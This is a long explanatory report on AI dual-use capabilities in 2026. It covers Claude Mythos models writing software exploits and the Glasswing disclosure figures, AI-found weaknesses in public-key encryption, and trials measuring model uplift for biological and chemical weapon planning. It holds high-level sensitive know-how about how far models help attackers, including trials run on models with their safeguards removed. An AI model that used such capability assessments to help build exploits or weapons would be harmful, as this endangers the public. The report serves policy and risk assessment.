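Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a developer that only wants to improve a model's programming will also make it better at writing exploits, and will have to remove or restrict that skill afterwards.

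The word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. Practice at debugging could teach a model a lot about corrupted memory without anyone calling it security training, and outsiders cannot inspect what Anthropic used. Irregular attributes the earlier jump to several causes, including better training data, better software around the models, and stronger reasoning. General coding skill probably explains much of the gain, but the public evidence is not enough to determine how much.

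Opus 4.6 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which shows that a model can gain the useful skill without the more dangerous one. But this gap did not last long. According to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models of February 2026 could barely write exploits even with most defences off, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave the model to selected defenders, an example of trusted access, which means giving a capability only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic began adding about 150 more organisations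 in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them. The figures cover all Claude models.

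| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, Anthropic had almost 38,000 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. But 3,225 of the reports to maintainers went out without this review, so some of them may be false alarms.

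Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving enough detail. VulnCheck's harsher *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and says attackers have used only two of them. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because Anthropic reports them privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them. VulnCheck also reports 217 fixes, based on Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard shows 629. Neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and concluded that part of the criticism is right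 and part rests on a misreading of the figures.

The value of the reports varies by project. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanning service that sends its findings directly to maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received and confirmed only six, all of low severity. In pancake's *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing software, describes receiving 372 reports and finding no false alarms. The maintainer runs the project alone as a hobby and has a policy of fixing and disclosing known flaws within 24 hours.

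### How large the advance was

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a "step up" over earlier models.

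The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 large software organisations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun to spend much more on looking for flaws, some of them with Anthropic's free credits. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla later fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview, but nobody has published a comparison in which both models had the same budget.

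The curl project is a better test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The later radare2 result suggests otherwise, since the maintainer had already fixed everything an OpenAI tool had found. But radare2 is only one project, and it has been audited much less than curl.

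So the clearest advance was in writing exploits, the skill that matters more for attack. That progress has continued. Epoch AI rated Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They point out that people also worried when fuzzing tools first appeared. Attackers did use them, but fuzzing became a standard way for developers to find flaws in their own code. Developers can check software before they release it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. They may also learn from the exploits. The researchers would have expected a standard protection to make the FreeBSD flaw harmless, and only the model's working exploit showed them that the protection did not apply.

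But a patch protects only the people who have installed it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. In the past, attackers usually needed time to work back from the patch to an exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch. Xiao and colleagues measured how far Mythos Preview shortens that delay. For Firefox, its first exploit would have been ready within an hour of the patch appearing in the public source code, and 18 days before users could install the patched version. For Windows, the model would have finished all eight exploits, at a cost of about $2,000 each, before Microsoft's automatic patching service for organisations delivered the update to any machine.

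These tests make the attacker's job look somewhat easier than it is. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows ones require the attacker to already have access to the machine. The tests also show that finding flaws faster is not enough to keep users safe, because each flaw that defenders fix publicly gives attackers another starting point. Many fixes in a short time could therefore make people who are slow to update less safe for a while.

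Some defenders are patching faster. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source maintainers have had more trouble. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

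In the short run, a model this capable would probably help attackers more than defenders, except where software updates itself quickly. Anthropic's restrictions delay this, but Cheng and colleagues expected in May that similar models would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The most exposed systems will be those that can hardly be patched, such as medical devices and the computers that run factories.

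## Weaknesses in encryption found by mathematical reasoning

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in mathematics that many programs share, so they affect even programs with no coding mistakes. Fixing them requires replacing the encryption method wherever it is used, whereas developers can patch software flaws one by one.

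### How encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With older methods, the sender and receiver had to share a secret key in advance. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret a second key that unscrambles it. This lets a browser open a secure connection to a bank it has never contacted. The two keys are mathematically related, so the method is secure only if working out the private key from the public one is extremely hard.

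Public-key encryption requires a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on multiplication. Anyone can multiply the prime numbers 7,907 and 7,919 by hand and get 62,615,533. Someone who has only the product and divides it by each prime in turn will find a factor on the 999th attempt. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes this approach infeasible. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method, relies on a different calculation that is also hard to reverse.

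A better idea can make such a problem much easier. The square root of 62,615,533 rounds up to 7,913, and 7,913² is 36, or 6², more than the original number. The number is therefore 7,913² − 6², so the two primes are 7,913 − 6 and 7,913 + 6. This takes one attempt instead of 999. It works so quickly only because the two primes are close together, and people who design RSA software avoid such pairs. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut of this sort. It can be found by reasoning alone, though using it may take a lot of computing power.

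Nobody has proved that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption can't be broken by a mathematical shortcut. Confidence in these methods comes mostly from decades of failed attempts to break them. People made nearly all of those attempts, so the failures are weaker evidence that AI models will fail too. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warns that AI mathematics might break them.

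Cryptographers measure security by the number of operations an attack needs. Suppose the best known attack on an encryption method takes 2¹²⁸ operations, and someone finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack needs about 268 million (2²⁸) times fewer operations. The table shows how long each attack would take on a computer that performs a billion billion operations a second.

| Operations needed | Time |
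|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 2 weeks |

A cryptographer might say that the 2¹⁰⁰ attack "breaks" the method, because the method no longer gives the security its designers promised, even though the attack would take 40,000 years. A report of a weakness can therefore be true while every message stays unreadable. Still, attacks tend to improve, and one more shortcut could cut the time to two weeks.

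### Why recorded messages are at risk

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today and store it while waiting for a way to read it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available."

Suppose a hospital sends records that should stay private for 30 years, and changes its encryption in 2030. A shortcut for breaking the old encryption, discovered in 2045, would still expose everything an eavesdropper recorded before the change, because the hospital cannot re-encrypt copies that somebody else holds. Digital signatures, which prove for example that a software update came from its maker, are less vulnerable to such late discoveries, because a forger gains little from breaking a signing key that nobody trusts any more.

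Governments were already planning to replace RSA and elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer could break both. Post-quantum methods rely on other problems that their designers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The US standards institute, NIST, has published standards for them, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

### The announcements of December 2026

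On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It told them to find and remove several methods that it does not approve for those networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but it did not describe any of these methods as broken. For systems that cannot yet change, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call. Edoardo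 Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

At first it was unclear what the agencies meant, because Anthropic had published research on post-quantum encryption two days before their warning. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as a response to that research. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which are in use now. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

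On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The agencies differed in tone. The joint US statement was fairly reassuring, while the NSA's advisory treated the discoveries as a significant threat. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. The NCSC called for "urgent action" but kept its existing timetable, and its chief executive recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Part of the difference is probably due to audience, since the NSA was addressing networks whose secrets can matter for decades and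 whose traffic foreign states are most likely to record.

The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to change encryption methods quickly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, who thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the change as a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Soghoian, an independent security expert, feared that rushing to replace encryption methods would itself take down important systems.

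Bitcoin, which depends on digital signatures, lost more than 20% of its value after the announcements, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). The loss came from news of a weakness, and nobody has reported an attack that uses one.

### What is public and what is withheld

| | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Methods affected | Some now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Their names |
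| The weaknesses | They lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | How much they speed up an attack, and whether it needs a quantum computer |
| The discovery | Each company made its own in recent months, while testing unreleased models | Techniques and exact dates |
| The danger | No immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost |

Soghoian collects several outsiders' guesses about the missing details. Most point to elliptic curves, particularly the widely used 256-bit ones. One is from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library and based his guess on which methods the NSA told operators to remove. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed any of these guesses.

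How autonomously the models worked is not public either. The companies wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", whereas ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models themselves. The companies' wording could equally describe a mathematician putting questions to a model one at a time or many copies of a model working unaided for weeks. The December findings are therefore strong evidence that AI can contribute to dangerous mathematics, but they don't show that it can do so without long-horizon autonomy.

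### Lattice research that outsiders can examine

Anthropic has published other work on breaking encryption, and outsiders can judge its importance. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two results that Claude Mythos produced in July: an attack on the HAWK signature scheme and an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. The papers of 30 November are about lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to these papers.

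A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper. On graph paper, it is easy to see which corner is nearest to a given dot, but in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, finding the nearest point is extremely hard without a convenient set of directions for moving around. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the secret key makes the grid easy to navigate. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them more efficient but may also give attackers more to exploit.

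Anthropic shared its results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers who advise researchers on how to disclose advances. The main result, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), is a quantum attack whose running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier attacks. For a structured lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the running time is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. The running time of earlier attacks grew almost exponentially.

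An attack whose operation count grows more slowly can still take more operations at some sizes. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 operations, and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ *n*)².

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

The new attack performs better only at the largest size. In the real standards *n* is always 256, and the stronger versions use more components instead of larger ones. CIRG estimated that Anthropic's attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions (the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms).

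CIRG therefore advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery would not break both. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

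The same research also gave defenders more reason to trust mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on those systems, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. It also found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers.

The lattice papers are good evidence of mathematical skill but much weaker evidence of danger, and they don't show how serious the withheld weaknesses are. CIRG assessed the mathematics and its consequences, but not how independently the model worked.

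### When the dangerous product is knowledge

An attack on an encryption method can fit in a document. Once someone writes it down, others can copy it freely, and its discoverer cannot take it back. People who use the attack may need a powerful computer, but they no longer need the AI model. They can therefore use it without long-horizon autonomy, even though finding the attack could depend heavily on it.

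An eavesdropper needs recorded traffic, enough computing power, and a method that makes the calculation feasible. An intelligence agency may already have the first two, so a new method could be all it lacks. An ordinary criminal with the same method might have neither. How much the method helps also depends on what the eavesdropper already knew. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. It is equally uncertain whether the NSA's foreign rivals knew.

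Finding weaknesses in encryption takes ordinary mathematical research skill. The US agencies' joint statement linked the danger to leading models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems. Someone can ask a model about factoring or lattices without mentioning encryption, and the answer may interest number theorists as much as spies. Defenders also have to search for attacks because, as Anthropic and OpenAI put it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

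This supports the claim that useful and dangerous skills overlap but does not prove it. The companies have not published how they trained the models, so specific training in codebreaking may have contributed. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards work without making the models worse at other mathematics, the overlap will matter less in practice.

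### Whether to publish, and whether to keep looking

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and hostile testing. She also argues that a few laboratories or one country cannot contain mathematical discoveries, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same ones. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

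Two companies separately found weaknesses, which supports Goldwasser's view, although the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. A third developer with a similar model might also find weaknesses.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless paused AI cryptography research at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. The agency is also considering security clearances for the researchers and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

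One of the sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up almost two thirds of the lead. This delay is a serious problem if foreign developers are searching for the same weaknesses, because defenders lose the chance to find them first.

The case is stronger for withholding a method that someone has already found. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and publication would give everyone the attack before most systems had changed. Defenders can start without the details, because the advice is to move to post-quantum standards whichever older method is weak. Secrecy also gives some protection to messages that eavesdroppers have already recorded, which later repairs can't protect. The longer an eavesdropper has to wait for the method,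 the fewer of those messages will still matter.

But withholding also harms defenders. Organisations that do not know which methods are weak cannot decide what to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check whether the official reassurance is justified. The NSA's involvement makes that reassurance harder to trust, because the agency both protects communications and breaks into them. Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it.

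The companies and agencies could name the affected methods without revealing the attack. This would help defenders set priorities, but it would also show rival researchers where to look. The announcements have already given those researchers a clue, because people search harder for a shortcut once they know one exists.

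## How much models help with biology and chemistry at a desk

Unlike attacking encryption, making a biological or chemical weapon requires a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. It also involves a lot of desk work, such as finding the right papers, designing experiments, writing protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and working out why an experiment failed. The literature calls such work "in silico" when it is done on a computer. Models now answer hard questions about desk work better than most specialists, but the plans people write with their help still contain serious mistakes.

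### The Virology Capabilities Test

AI developers commonly measure their models' practical knowledge of viruses with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. The original version has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work, many with images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the test's writers wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

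According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer picks out every true statement and no false ones.

All-or-nothing marking makes this gap look larger than it is. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly will get all seven statements in a question right about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). With an 89% chance per statement, that rises to about 44%. So o3 may have been only moderately more reliable than the experts on each statement. The strict marking is still reasonable, since one wrong judgement can ruin an experiment.

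Scores rose further and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026. On a slightly updated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and Anthropic reports 59% for the earlier Mythos 5. Epoch AI points out that most other sets of biology questions stopped being useful for comparing models much sooner, because the models got nearly everything right.

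Open-weight models are close behind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of the VCT. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. No company can withdraw these models or check who uses them.

In the main VCT results, a model answers each question once, without help. The high scores are therefore good evidence that a single answer can contain expert knowledge. They are weaker evidence that a model would help someone in a real laboratory, because whoever wrote the question had already noticed and described the problem, while a beginner at the bench may not know that anything has gone wrong.

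The test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures only abilities that legitimate virologists need. Its scores therefore cannot distinguish a model that would help a vaccine laboratory from one that would help an attacker.

### A trial with 57 novices

A model's own score doesn't show how much a person gains by using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured that gain for 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models.

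Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. The tasks came from eight sets, and the longest allowed 13 hours. According to Scale AI's summary, the researchers recorded progress every 30 minutes.

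Participants with access to models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. They decided what to ask, compared the replies and continued the work themselves. So although the tasks were long, the models mostly gave single answers. The main exception was Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report by itself. Participants could use it once an hour.

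Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the change in accuracy. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The paper's own adjusted figure is just over 17%. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, a large uplift, but novices with models still got most questions wrong.

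On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Experts using the internet but no models had taken four of the eight question sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices probably had longer, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from extra time.

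Models made no clear difference on one long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find it. If so, much of a model's help to novices comes from finding and combining literature, and it helps less when someone already knows what to read. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the result may have other causes.

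### Who holds the skill

Novices with models often did worse than the same kinds of models working alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on laboratory research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert academic knowledge | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Someone who copied the best model's answers on the molecular biology test would have scored nearly twice as high as the novices did. The novices lost marks by writing poor prompts, trusting the wrong model or overruling correct answers, so their scores reflected only part of the models' expertise.

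Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This supports the claim that a model's research skills can be dangerous without long-horizon autonomy. A person who doesn't understand virology can get an expert answer about it just by asking the model and believing the reply. It also means uplift could grow even if models don't improve, as people learn how to use the ones they have.

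Humanity's Last Exam is the exception in the table, but not a very convincing one. The researchers stopped collecting data for it early because its questions are public and a few participants found them online.

Deferring to the model is a good strategy only when the model is usually right, and the novices were poor judges of whether it was. When novices with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were correct only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Models made them somewhat better at judging their own answers, but they were still overconfident.

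### Weaknesses of the trial

The groups were small. Ten people did the written tests, and the other 47 were spread over several long tasks. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, which an ordinary novice would lack.

The trial's participants knew whether they had access to models, which would have been hard to hide, and those without access may have tried less hard because they expected to do badly. Most of those who did the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues say this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave those with only a search engine little reason to persist with hard questions. A determined attacker would persist, so the trial may overstate how much models would help one.

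Claude Opus 4 came out about halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it and it had no significant effect on the results. By late 2026 all the models in the study are old, so its results probably understate how much models can now help a novice with a desk task.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly work. The evidence for this is weak, because the figure comes from software that searched participants' writing for complaints, and many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory work that safeguards are not meant to block.

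### When experts write whole plans

Making a weapon takes a series of steps that must all work, but questions test only one step at a time, so Anthropic has run trials in which people write a complete plan. Its earlier trials gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use Claude. Zhang and colleagues say that such trials had only 8 to 10 participants, and that the uplift from Claude was one reason Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

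In later trials, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Specialists graded the protocols against a list that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The models had their safeguards removed, so the results measure the models' knowledge, which is more than the public versions would give a user.

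Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published account of testing the model, that biologists who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. The protocols written with Opus 4.5 had an average of 5.8 critical failures. In the next trial, 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Anthropic describes their protocols as significantly better than those of six biologists without it. But none of the 12 wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures.

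A protocol with four critical failures is as useless as one with ten until somebody corrects them. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of *f* failures would imply a (1 − *f*/18)¹⁸ chance of avoiding them all. The table shows this chance for each average.

| Model the biologists used | Average critical failures | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|
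| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.6 | 1 in 850,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |
| Anthropic's mark for a notable result | 1.8 | 1 in 7 |

The last column is only an illustration. Biologists probably tend to fail at the same few hard steps, which would make the true chances lower. The trials also allowed between two and four days, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, the number of failures has roughly halved, and the calculation shows that another halving could raise the chance of a flawless plan from negligible to substantial. Finding serious flaws in every plan is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Success at writing software exploits rose suddenly for a similar reason.

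Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times with tools but no human help. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols from biologists who had the model's help. As in the trial with novices, the people seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, even though these biologists had PhDs.

Even a perfect protocol would not be a virus. Anthropic stresses that the procedure is difficult to carry out even for experts.

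### Why expertise still matters

In other trials, participants had to plan a biological catastrophe from beginning to end. Ten biologists each spent up to 16 hours on this with Mythos Preview, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Every team's plan had critical gaps, whereas established experts could consistently write largely feasible plans.

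Testers made similar complaints about each model. The models preferred elaborate designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, presented guesses as confidently as facts, and developed users' bad ideas without questioning them. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Using a model may therefore improve novices' scores the most, as Zhang and colleagues found, while experts get closer to a plan that works.

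Models did better in an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored every pair with one. Graders estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a repeat with Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their proposals from those of the non-specialists.

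The crop exercise shows that a model can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge when the user already has general training in biology. It does not show that models help more with defence than with attack, because the graders scored quality and feasibility and did not fail a proposal for a single fatal error. No team worked without a model, so the time saved is an estimate.

Anthropic has concluded that its recent models may be able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, so it restricts the models. It does not think they can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees with the second conclusion but objects that the decision may rest on the judgement of fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

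### The Beam trial

In November 2026 Reflection AI published a trial with people who had much less training. The 20 participants had non-scientific backgrounds and no more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, something scientists have already done and described. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements.

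Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

The same two models beat expert virologists on the VCT, with Beam scoring 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%. The VCT gives people statements to judge, while the plan required them to know which questions to ask and to put the answers in order. Most people with no scientific training evidently couldn't do that in an afternoon, even with a model that knew a lot of virology.

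Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial cannot show this because it compared the models only with each other and had no group using the internet alone. Refusals may partly explain the low scores. In a separate test, the released version of Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, and Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Someone with the skill to retrain an open-weight model can make it refuse much less often.

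Averages and medians are also the wrong figures here, because if many people try to make a weapon, the danger comes from the few who do best. With one high score in a group of ten, the true share of people who could do as well might plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A score of 56 doesn't mean the plan would have worked, and nobody tested it in a laboratory.

### Chemistry

There is much less evidence about chemistry. In November 2025 Anthropic said it ran no chemical tests of its own under its safety policy because it prioritized biology. For Mythos Preview, it had two specialists in chemical weapons defence question the model, and their impressions matched those of the biologists.

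The June 2026 system card describes a small trial on the design of new chemical agents. Seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5, and three others had only the internet. Those who used the model judged that it made up for expertise they lacked, and Anthropic reports a significant uplift. But with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result. The planned attacks were plausible on paper but faced physical and production problems that the model could not solve.

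Specialists who tested the same model rated its help at or near the level of a knowledgeable colleague, higher than biologists typically rated it. They also found mistakes in arithmetic and in the notation for molecules. Invented quantities in the model's answers were worded as confidently as real ones. Telling them apart required recalculating them, which a trained chemist can do but a novice probably can't.

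Three chemistry experts tested Mythos 5.1. Two rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero, meaning its information was no better than a textbook or a simple web search. With only three experts and such wide disagreement, it remains unclear how much the model helps with chemistry.

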